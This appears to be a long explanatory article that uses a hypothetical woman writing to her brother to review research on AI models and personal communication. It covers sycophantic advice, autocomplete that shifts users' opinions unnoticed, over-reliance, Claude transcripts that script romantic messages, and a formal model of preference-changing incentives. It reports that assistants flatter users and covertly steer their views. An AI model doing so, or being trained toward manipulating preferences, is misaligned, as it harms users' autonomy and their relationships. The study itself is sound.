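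No study has compared how often close friends and AI systems disagree with the same person about the same conflict. Even if both agreed with Ana equally often, she might give their agreement different weight. Suppose she is initially 50% sure that she is in the right, and knows that Carla would back her 95% of the time if she were right and 75% if she were wrong. Carla's support should then raise her confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56%. If she thinks the assistant is neutral and would back her 80% of the time if she were right and 20% if she were wrong, its support raises her confidence to 80%. But if it actually backs 90% of people who are right and, like the models on the Reddit posts, 51% of those who are wrong, her confidence should rise only to 64%.

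All of these figures except the 51% are invented. People also don't always discount human flattery. In the second of the *Science* experiments, the same sycophantic reply had as much influence whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. But that person was a stranger, not a friend they knew tended to take their side.

An assistant can also make Ana less likely to ask Carla. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand, than those who had used the neutral one. Both differences were small. But if Ana never brings the problem up, a friend who would have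 disagreed with her can't do so. Carla could also ring Ben and ask him about the 14th, which the assistant on Ana's phone can't do.

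## How writing with an assistant changes the writer's views

When the assistant tells Ana that Ben is avoiding her, she knows she is reading an opinion and can argue with it. A suggested sentence is harder to recognise as an influence because it becomes part of her own message once she accepts it. In experiments on social and political questions, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved toward its view, mostly without noticing. Nobody has yet tested whether writing with such an assistant also shifts a person's feelings about a brother.

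### The autocomplete experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved people about as far the other way. Both shifts were small, around a fifth of a standard deviation. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team found the same pattern with another topic.

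Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask people what they had believed before it, because asking earlier might have committed them to an answer. The assistant affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people probably remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. If someone asked Ana in October what she had wanted from Ben in March, her memory might be wrong in the same way.

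*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing, instead of getting suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey question about testing, hidden among unrelated ones.

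The survey used a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". On average, people who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. That could mean that everyone moved a little, or that about half of them moved a full point and the rest did not move.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so it didn't depend on participants' memory. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with the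 assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while people without it did not.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its text, and their views shifted too. Because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But that difference probably made their shift harder to see. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing began further from its position.

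### Why warnings did not help

About three-quarters of the people given the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people noticed a slant when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it didn't.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. In the second experiment, they told some people about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others immediately after it. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

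One possible reason is that people can't correct for the bias unless they know what they would have thought without the assistant. If Ana learns from a warning that her assistant tends to make Ben sound evasive, she still doesn't know what she would have thought of him without it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings may need to appear next to the biased suggestions while people are writing, but the team has not tested this.

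Asking users whether a draft says what they mean may not help much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, yet they routinely preferred its text to their own and agreed that it reflected their views.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain good arguments that persuade people. Another is self-perception, the theory that people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done. Ana may conclude that she wants to set a limit with Ben because she has just written that she needs to. A third explanation is that suggestions direct which reasons a writer thinks of. If the assistant begins a sentence about cancelled visits, Ana will think about those and may never consider the two weeks in August.

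These explanations make different predictions.

| | Reading the arguments as a list | Accepting none of the text | A warning about bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments persuade | Works about as well | People still shift | Should help, as people discount a biased source |
| People infer views from their writing | Works less well | People shift only if their own sentences lean that way | Should help, as they can attribute the wording to the assistant |
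| Suggestions direct which reasons come to mind | Works less well | People still shift | Should help little |
| What happened | Worked less well | People still shifted | Did not help |

The results fit the last explanation best, but none of these tests is conclusive. People saw the list all at once before they started writing, whereas the suggestions appeared as they wrote and continued their own sentences. The same argument might be more persuasive when it is well timed. People who accepted no suggestions may still have put the assistant's points in their own words, then inferred their views from what they had written.

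In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and interviewed 19 new participants while showing each a replay of their own session. Many interviewees said that when they paused to think and a suggestion appeared, they stopped looking for their own next idea and asked themselves whether they agreed with it. If they roughly agreed, they kept the suggestion and added examples from their own lives.

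One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own. A third disliked the assistant's cheerful view, so they deleted its text and argued against that view, but the assistant had still chosen the subject. Participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, though they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

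In the logs, seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that the person wrote about it in their own words by 1.65. If each outcome had a 20% chance without a suggestion, seeing one would raise the chances to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

Some of this association probably arises because the assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone who had already started writing about bullying would see more suggestions about bullying. Random assignment avoids this problem for the essays as a whole, and people given the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone. But those essays include suggestions that people accepted, so the evidence that suggestions changed what people wrote in their own words is only correlational.

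Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the explanation that the assistant simply persuaded writers. They reason that persuasion should change a writer's mind gradually, but the essays leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. The argument is weaker than it seems because a first sentence can include text the writer accepted from the assistant, so its slant doesn't show when the writer's own opinion changed.

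The data best support the idea that suggestions steer which reasons people consider, probably with some help from self-perception, though Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to isolate one mechanism. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. If suggestions work by steering attention, this is a sensible precaution, and Ana was taking it when she wrote her own angry draft before asking for a softer one. She would be more open to influence if she let the assistant start the message.

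### What older research on writing and choosing shows

Psychologists have long asked people to write essays against their own opinions and then measured whether those opinions changed. The usual explanation for a change was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the beliefs. This explanation predicts a larger change in people who felt free to refuse the task, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

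Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in many laboratories. People who wrote against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but a greater sense of choice made no significant difference (*Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science*, Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024). So writing for the other side seems to change opinions, though perhaps not because of dissonance. It also makes people search for reasons they would normally ignore, which is close to what Bhat and colleagues observed.

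Ana also makes many small choices when she writes with an assistant, and choosing something may make people like it more. In the classic experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate the items again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warned that this design has a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen had pointed out in 2010.

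The flaw comes from treating ratings as exact. Suppose someone rates two holidays 6 out of 10, but really likes one at 6.5 and the other at 5.5. They will probably choose the one they like more. If their next ratings are more accurate, a one-point gap will appear, even though the choice revealed a preference they already had and didn't change it.

Later work suggests that the flaw doesn't explain the whole effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, point out that the effect also appears when people choose without knowing which item they are picking, so the choice can't reveal what they already liked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, analyzed experiments that avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change preferences. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices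 we make* describes a study in which people rated a holiday destination higher both immediately after choosing it and three years later, but only when they had made the choice themselves rather than having a computer make it for them.

Suppose the assistant offers Ana two replies she likes equally. One says she can't keep doing this alone and will set some limits, and the other asks Ben which weekends he could manage. If she picks the first, she may want limits a little more than before. Her freedom to accept or reject each suggestion, which developers often present as a safeguard, does protect her from sending words she dislikes. But the holiday study suggests that choosing freely may be part of what makes a preference change. However, picking a sentence is rather different from picking a holiday, and none of these studies involved feelings about a relative.

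### From public issues to a brother

We can therefore only infer whether drafting messages to Ben changes how Ana feels about him. The autocomplete experiments measured attitudes to public issues, shortly after a single writing session. The researchers also biased the assistants deliberately. When Jakesch and colleagues checked the full sentences their assistant had suggested, 86% took the intended side. No one has instructed Ana's assistant to turn her against Ben, but if it tends to favor her side when giving advice, its drafts may do the same.

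Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as their topic partly because most people don't have entrenched views about it. Ana has known Ben for decades, so a few suggested sentences are unlikely to change whether she loves him. They are more likely to change her view of why he cancelled on the 14th, because she has little evidence about that. Her view of why he cancelled also affects what she wants from him next.

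Some evidence comes from judgements of other people's emotions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They switched on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and on 0.3% where it agreed. The AI was biased, and working with it increased the participants' bias. But participants were judging strangers, and the AI stated its answer openly instead of suggesting text for them to send.

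*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev et al., 2026) comes closer to Ana's situation. In the study, 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then reworded each account to be more constructive, keeping it in the first person. It used cognitive reframing, a technique therapists use to help people see a problem in a more balanced way. Participants rated their feelings and their own text, then read the new version and rated it and their feelings again.

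| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Average change |
|---|---|
| Negative feelings | −0.61 |
| Text reflects the person I am now | −1.29 |
| Text reflects the person I want to be | +0.61 |
| Text feels like mine | −1.93 |

One participant had written about difficulties with a past relationship. The AI's version used the word "beneficial", and she said she had never thought about the relationship that way. Another said the new text reminded her of more ways to stay in touch with her parents. In both cases, a small change of wording seems to have given the participant a new way to think about someone close to her.

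Others rejected what the AI wrote. One woman complained that it had smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". A man crossed out a claim that he was committed to embracing his identity, because he wasn't confident enough to say it aloud. The participant who had welcomed the word "beneficial" also asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" when the AI wrote plans for her in the first person.

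The study had no control group, so some of the drop in negative feelings might have come from writing about the problem or from time passing. It also used an older model in a single session in 2024, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how participants felt about the people in their stories. Still, the study suggests that people notice more when an AI rewrites a story about their own life than when it finishes a sentence about fracking. Participants knew what had happened and how it felt, and they saw a whole new account at once, whereas autocomplete adds a few words at a time, and each addition may look harmless.

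Drafting with an assistant could therefore plausibly shift how Ana explains Ben's behaviour, especially when she has no strong explanation of her own. Any one message would probably have a small effect, and the effect could be good for them both. The softened reply had Ana say that she knew the distance was hard on Ben. If writing affects people as these experiments suggest, sending that sentence might make her think about his long drive more often and become more patient with him.

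### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could recruit adults who have a mild, continuing disagreement with a sibling. A few weeks before the writing task, each person would rate how warmly they feel toward the sibling, explain the sibling's behavior as they see it, and rank several ways of settling the disagreement. Asking for explanations and rankings separately would help show whether the assistant had changed a belief, a preference, or both.

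Everyone would then write the sibling a real message. The researchers would randomly assign people to write

- alone,
- with an ordinary commercial assistant,
- with an assistant whose suggestions assume that the sibling has good reasons,
- alone, after reading a list of that assistant's suggestions, or
- with that assistant, after first writing down their own reasons.

The researchers would need to repeat the questions before anyone sent the message, because a kind message may get a kind reply, which would give Ana a good reason to feel warmer toward Ben. A second survey a month later, this time including the sibling, would show whether any change had lasted and whether the sibling had noticed it.

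To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, measured in standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 16 / *d*² people in each group. For an effect of 0.2, about what Jakesch and colleagues found, that comes to 400. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.7, taking the earlier answers into account reduces the number to

400 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 204,

or about 1,000 people across the five groups. Comparing two versions of the assistant with each other would take more, since the difference between them is probably smaller.

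The design leaves out an assistant that makes the sibling look bad, although Ana has most reason to worry about that case. Testing one could damage real families, and the researchers couldn't count on repairing the damage by explaining the bias afterwards, because doing so did nothing to reverse the shift in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment. They could study such an assistant more safely by using disagreements that the siblings have already settled and messages that nobody sends.

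If, before getting a reply, people who wrote with the kind assistant felt warmer toward their sibling than people who wrote alone, that would show that writing with an assistant can change feelings about a real person. If the list worked just as well, plain persuasion would be the more likely cause. If the effect disappeared when people first wrote down their own reasons, that would support the idea that suggestions steer attention, and Naaman's habit would be good advice for family messages too. If the groups didn't differ, a long shared history may be enough to keep the wording of a single message from changing how people feel.

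## Handing over personal messages again and again

The co-writing experiments tested people over a session or two, but Ana has used her assistant for months. In spring she wrote an angry draft, asked for a softer one, and got a civil answer from Ben. She did the same the next time. After a while she stopped writing drafts and told the assistant what had happened. By summer she was opening it even when Ben only asked how their mother had slept.

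Handing over personal messages to an AI assistant may be a harmless convenience, like letting a phone remember numbers, or it may be a loop in which each message a person hands over leaves them less able or less willing to write the next one. Researchers have some evidence for separate parts of that loop, but they have not followed the same people for long enough to see whether it happens.

### How the habit could feed itself

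*Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026) describes a loop in students' emails to their instructors. A student who doubts their own writing asks an AI system to write the whole email. They check that it sounds like them and not like AI, perhaps cut a sentence, and send it. If the reply is friendly, the student learns that the system writes good emails but gains little confidence in their own. They have also skipped working out what to ask for and how to put it. The next email is just as hard, so they hand that over too.

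Only the first step has direct support, and Ren and Cho present the rest as a hypothesis. The students named low confidence as a reason for using AI, though the findings come from a preliminary analysis of six interviews. The students also delegated far less with people they knew well. They reported using AI in 78% of their channels to staff, such as email to an instructor, and in 20% of their channels to peers.

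Better evidence that delegation can weaken a skill comes from arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a random half of their participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then took it away. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those given the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. People who had mostly asked it for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in use may not have caused this last gap, although the two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who reasoned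 more on their own while help was available improved more.

Using AI to write may improve people's own writing. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught 2,238 people five rules of clear professional writing. Some then practised on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote text by those rules, some practised alone, and some didn't practise. The AI group typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, yet they wrote better letters afterwards without AI, and still did so a day later. In another experiment, people who only read a letter the tool had revised improved as much as people who practised with it.

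The AI group seems to have learned from the example. A rewritten letter shows the choices the writer could have made, whereas the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it. The test somewhat favoured the AI group, because raters scored the letters on the same five rules the tool applied. When other readers chose between pairs of letters, they picked the AI group's 54% of the time and the solo group's 50%.

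Ana could learn from her assistant's drafts in the same way, for instance to mention Ben's long drive before her own tiredness. But a good text to Ben depends on what he is like and what happened last week, whereas the rules for a cover letter hold for almost any employer. Ren and Cho point out that a generated email addresses a generic professor, with none of the history between the two people. Ana might get better at writing gentle messages in general without getting better at knowing what to say to her brother.

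The only evidence for the last step, from lost confidence back to the assistant, is people's own accounts. In *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 social media posts about autistic people's use of ChatGPT. One user had relied on it more and more because it worked, until they "couldn't even send an email" without asking it what to say. Coco, one of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, wondered whether she would still communicate well if she stopped using AI, and whether people would accept the real her.

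*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who felt dependent typically used them several times a day, and the rest several times a week. Some had AI help them console friends and family, and some felt their abilities were fading. The study didn't test those abilities, and the 74 mostly disagreed with the statements in standard questionnaires on AI dependence. The questionnaires may not cover what troubles them, or people may call themselves dependent when they mean they use something a lot.

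Handing over a few personal messages doesn't have to lead to handing over all of them. Wan and Hwang's interviewees tended to use AI less once it had helped their relationships.

### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, is the largest study of such conversations. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for three ways an assistant might distort how people run their own lives.

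| What the assistant may distort | Sign of potential distortion | Most common subject | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms or invents doubtful claims | What other people think and feel | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral judgements to it | People in the user's life | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over choices or actions that involve their values | Personal relationships | 0.018% |

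To protect privacy, Claude models did most of the reading. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and summarised groups of similar conversations. The phrases quoted in these summaries illustrate what users wrote but are not their exact words.

Sharma and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it on everything except severe cases. The screening step also dropped a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

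Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, the highest rate of any subject, compared with below 1% for software development. The 8% is rough because it depends on how the model separated mild from moderate cases, and the validation accepted ratings that were off by one level.

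The distorted beliefs came more often from an assistant agreeing with what the user already suspected than from invented facts. It might declare that someone the user described was clearly a narcissist. When users asked for moral verdicts, it called their partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from the relationship. Ana's assistant does this more mildly when it tells her that Ben is avoiding her.

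With actions, the most common pattern was for Claude to write a complete script. In one group of conversations, users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send each message with little or no change and came straight back for the next one.

One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. The summary gives their reactions as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Some of the messages led to rejection or made a conflict worse.

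### Potential harm and actual harm

The 8% and the 0.018% measure different things. Sharma and colleagues explain potential with the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. The doctor could easily lead the patient astray, but a good one doesn't. Similarly, if Ana asks the assistant to write a message telling Ben that she will no longer cover weekends, and she sends it, the conversation shows potential for a distorted action. The action is distorted only if the message goes against what she values, and not if the assistant helped her say something she has wanted to say since March.

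A transcript rarely shows which of these happened. The researchers could count an action as actually distorted only when the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, usually by expressing regret. Ana might regret the message in August and never mention it to the assistant, or never notice that it wasn't what she meant. Ben might be hurt, but his reaction wouldn't be recorded because he isn't part of the conversation.

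So the 0.018% rate, about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations, is probably too low. If only one in ten people who regretted an action told Claude in the same conversation, the true rate would be 0.18%, or about one in 550. The failure to detect any actually distorted value judgements is also weak evidence that there were none, because someone who has adopted the assistant's verdict on their partner will probably think of it as their own.

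Transcripts also leave out benefits. Ben might ring that evening, relieved that Ana had finally said something, and they might agree on a rota, but the transcript would end with her request for a script. The classifiers rated only risk, so they couldn't record that a conversation had gone well for the user. They also processed each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish someone sending a first difficult message from someone who hadn't written their own for a year.

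### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, for all three kinds. So did those in which users showed signs of actually having adopted a false belief. But conversations with signs of actually distorted actions or value judgements scored well below average. (The rated conversations evidently included some distorted judgements, though the December sample had none.)

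Low ratings are unsurprising where the signs of distortion include regret. The high ratings are harder to interpret, because users may have liked being told what they wanted to hear or may have found the scripts useful. Either way, the ratings don't show how the messages turned out, which makes approval a risky signal to train on. Distortion also became more common in these data over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

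They then tested a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over, such as a user asking what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of these replies. If the preference model gave higher scores to replies that took over, the chosen replies should have taken over more often as the sets grew.

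The share hardly changed. The preference model neither strongly rewarded replies that took over nor discouraged them. This is more reassuring than the users' ratings, but it suggests that training with such a model wouldn't remove the problem. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference.

### People who gain from the help

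The benefits have been studied less on this scale, but people describe them clearly. For an early diary study, *From Text to Self*, Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024) had people use tools such as ChatGPT on their real messages for a week and record what they first wrote, what the tool produced and what they sent. In 226 usable entries, satisfaction averaged 7.1 out of 10. It rose from 5.7 on the first day to 7.4 on later days, apparently as people learned to use the tools.

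Participants said they felt less anxious and put off fewer replies. One wrote while distressed and thought it would otherwise have taken two more days. People writing in a second language felt more confident, especially when addressing a large group. One participant used AI to write more kindly to their mother, instead of in their usual "passive-aggressive" style. Another had expected to feel inauthentic but didn't, because he was still the one shaping the text.

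The study was small, and its roughly 16 participants were paid to use the tools. They were less satisfied with messages to friends and family than with formal ones (6.3 against 7.6), and only 29 entries were important personal messages. Many complained that the tools wrote too much and exaggerated their emotions. A few already worried about overreliance, including one who now wrote only the main point and left the rest to AI.

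Some people find it hard to write or read messages, and practice may not fix this. The autistic users in Ma and colleagues' collection used ChatGPT to soften blunt drafts and explain confusing texts. One user wanted to tell a colleague that contacting them three times in a week had brought only a vague promise of "later", and that people were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a calm note that made clear whose job it was to fix the problem. Haroon and Dogar (2024) built *TwIPS*, a texting app for autistic users that explains the tone of an incoming message, including sarcasm, figures of speech and emojis.

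The same help can have drawbacks for autistic people. It is useful with colleagues but may leave them lonely with friends. Many already hide their autistic traits to fit in, a tiring habit known as masking. The user who could no longer send an email alone called ChatGPT "the ultimate masking", because other people were getting on with an algorithm's performance and not with them.

*LaMPost* (Goodman, Buehler and colleagues, 2022), an early test of an AI email tool with 19 dyslexic adults, found less conflict of this sort. Participants especially liked the rewriting and subject-line features, and knowing that AI was involved didn't change how independent or capable they felt. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time might not be accurate enough for these users. Newer models have probably reduced this problem.

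Suggestions matter more for people who speak through a device, because they become part of everyday speech. Generic suggestions rarely sound like the person, and correcting them is slow. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person study, explores a communication aid personalised with the author's own language. The aid could make speech faster, but the author censored slang and dark humour from its data, which left them less free to speak in their own way.

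AI can also help people with a conversation without writing any of it. *VChatter* (2025) presents a system that aims to get socially anxious people into real conversations by letting them practise feared situations with AI characters, as they might in exposure therapy. The ten people who tried it became less anxious and felt less isolated, but ten is too few to show how well it works.

### Building a skill or replacing it

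Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of help in *Supporting Without Taking Over*. They had 401 people write about what they were grateful for, about half of them in a letter to a particular person. The assistant asked some writers questions when they paused, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby, and offered others words to finish their sentence. After one writer greeted their father and began a sentence, it suggested thanking him for always being there.

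People felt better afterwards whether the AI offered wording or asked questions. Those offered wording found the system easier to use and had a larger rise in positive feelings, while those asked questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own. Among people offered wording, the more they accepted, the less control they felt they had. Everyone used AI, so the experiment can't show whether either version was better than writing without it. It also didn't test whether anyone could write a better letter later.

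It does suggest why people might choose the help that teaches them less. Ren and Cho make a similar point about students: a tool that has them try first must compete with a finished email every time they face a blank page. Still, people can learn from finished advice if they look for the pattern in it. Maggie, another of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, noticed that the AI always began with empathy and then made its suggestions. She started doing this herself, acknowledging the other person's good intentions before giving her own view.

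Help that replaces a skill isn't always worse. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less in charge of their life. On their account, losing a skill matters when people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. A dyslexic person who never spells another word unaided can still do all three, and so can someone who speaks through a device, provided it says what they mean.

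By this test, Ana can safely forget how to phrase a polite request. It would be worse if she stopped working out why Ben cancelled and what she wants from him. Writing the angry draft in spring made her articulate that she minded about March. If she now tells the assistant only that he has cancelled again and asks it to write a reply, it has to decide what the message is about, and she may never think about that herself.

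A skill can also matter because the assistant won't always be there. One of Fu and colleagues' participants worried about sounding better in writing than in person. If their mother falls again, Ana and Ben may have to decide about the care home in a hospital corridor, with no time to ask the assistant for a draft.

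## How training can reward changing what users want

By summer, Ana has the assistant write nearly all her messages to Ben and has come to prefer it that way. She may simply have drifted into this, but training could also favour an assistant that causes such a change, because a user who likes having the assistant write everything will rate it highly for doing so. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a formal model to show when this can happen.

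### A user who can change

AI researchers usually describe a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step a system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. A single function determines every reward. This works for chess, where the rules for winning stay the same throughout the game, but Ana's idea of a good week with Ben changed between March and October.

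Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward function change, including in response to the system's actions. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | For Ana |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible situations outside the person's head | What she and Ben have written so far |
| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, each written θ | Wanting to write to Ben herself, or wanting the assistant to do it |
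| *A* | The actions open to the system | Take over this week's messages, or leave them to her |
| *T* | The chance of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action | How likely a takeover is to change what she wants |
| *R*θ | The score that a person in state θ gives to an action and its result | Her rating of the week |

A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges what the system does. The assistant changes θ when it correctly tells Ana about a free weekend carer, and also when it gives her months of slanted advice about Ben. The model has no criterion for which of these changes is good for her.

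Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with doing nothing. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action at every step, and π₀ is the policy of never intervening. People change under π₀ too, as Ana might tire of Ben's excuses without any assistant. The natural evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states when the system follows π₀. A policy influences the person if it makes those probabilities different:

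P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

An influence incentive exists when every policy that earns the highest score changes how the person's preferences would otherwise develop. If even one top-scoring policy does not, there is no incentive in this sense.

By this definition, we should compare Ana in October with how she would have been that month without an assistant, not with how she was in March. Nobody can observe that difference for one person, though an experiment could estimate it for a group. For some systems, it is also unclear what would count as the system doing nothing.

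### The takeover

Suppose that each week the assistant either takes over Ana's messages to Ben or leaves them to her. She dislikes the first week of takeover and scores it −10. By the end of that week she has got used to the relief, and she scores every later takeover week +10. She scores any week in which she writes her own messages 0, both before and after this change.

Suppose also that training adds up the scores Ana gives at the time, so that each week counts according to what she wants that week. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward. If the assistant takes over every week for *H* weeks, the first week scores −10 and the other *H* − 1 weeks score +10 each, so the total is

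−10 + 10(*H* − 1) = 10(*H* − 2).

Leaving her messages alone scores 0 however long it goes on. Constant takeover therefore wins once *H* is greater than 2.

| Weeks | Scored by what she wants each week | Scored by her first preferences | Scored by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| 2 | 0 | −20 | +20 |
| 3 | +10 | −30 | +30 |
| 10 | +80 | −100 | +100 |
| 26 | +240 | −260 | +260 |

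At two weeks the totals tie, so there is no influence incentive. From three weeks on, every top-scoring policy includes a takeover. After half a year the assistant has earned 240 points for something Ana would have scored at −260 in March.

The example simplifies one in the paper, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first push at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further push at +100, so the system soon makes up the loss.

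The length of time needed depends on the numbers. If the first takeover costs *c* points and each later week earns *g* points more than leaving her alone would, takeover wins when

*H* > 1 + *c* / *g*.

With *c* at 10 and *g* at 1, that takes more than 11 weeks, but a small lasting gain can eventually outweigh a large initial dislike.

Real-time reward can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Suppose Ana at first scores a week of writing her own messages at 5 and a week of takeover at 0. A takeover makes her score everything 20 points higher, so her own writing now gets 25 and a takeover gets 20. She still prefers to write for herself. But over ten weeks of takeover, the first week scores 0 and the other nine score 20 each, for a total of 180, while ten weeks without a takeover total 50. Carroll and colleagues, who give these numbers, see this as a reason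 to doubt that real-time reward is a good goal. It treats scores from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale. Training on satisfaction ratings does the same, so it can reward making users easier to please as well as pleasing them.

This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to manipulate Ana and has no idea what she wants. Training strengthens the variations in behaviour that score higher, so if versions that take over more often earn higher totals, training moves toward them. The definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of a system rewarded only for acting at random. If its random behaviour happened to change people, it would have an influence incentive, even though its score never depended on what anyone wanted.

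### Why a shorter horizon is not a reliable fix

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the score. With a horizon of one week, the assistant in the example gains nothing by beginning a takeover, because its score would include only the −10. Some researchers had recommended short horizons as a precaution. Others had found influence incentives even at a horizon of one step, or had argued that a longer horizon could remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon has three separate effects.

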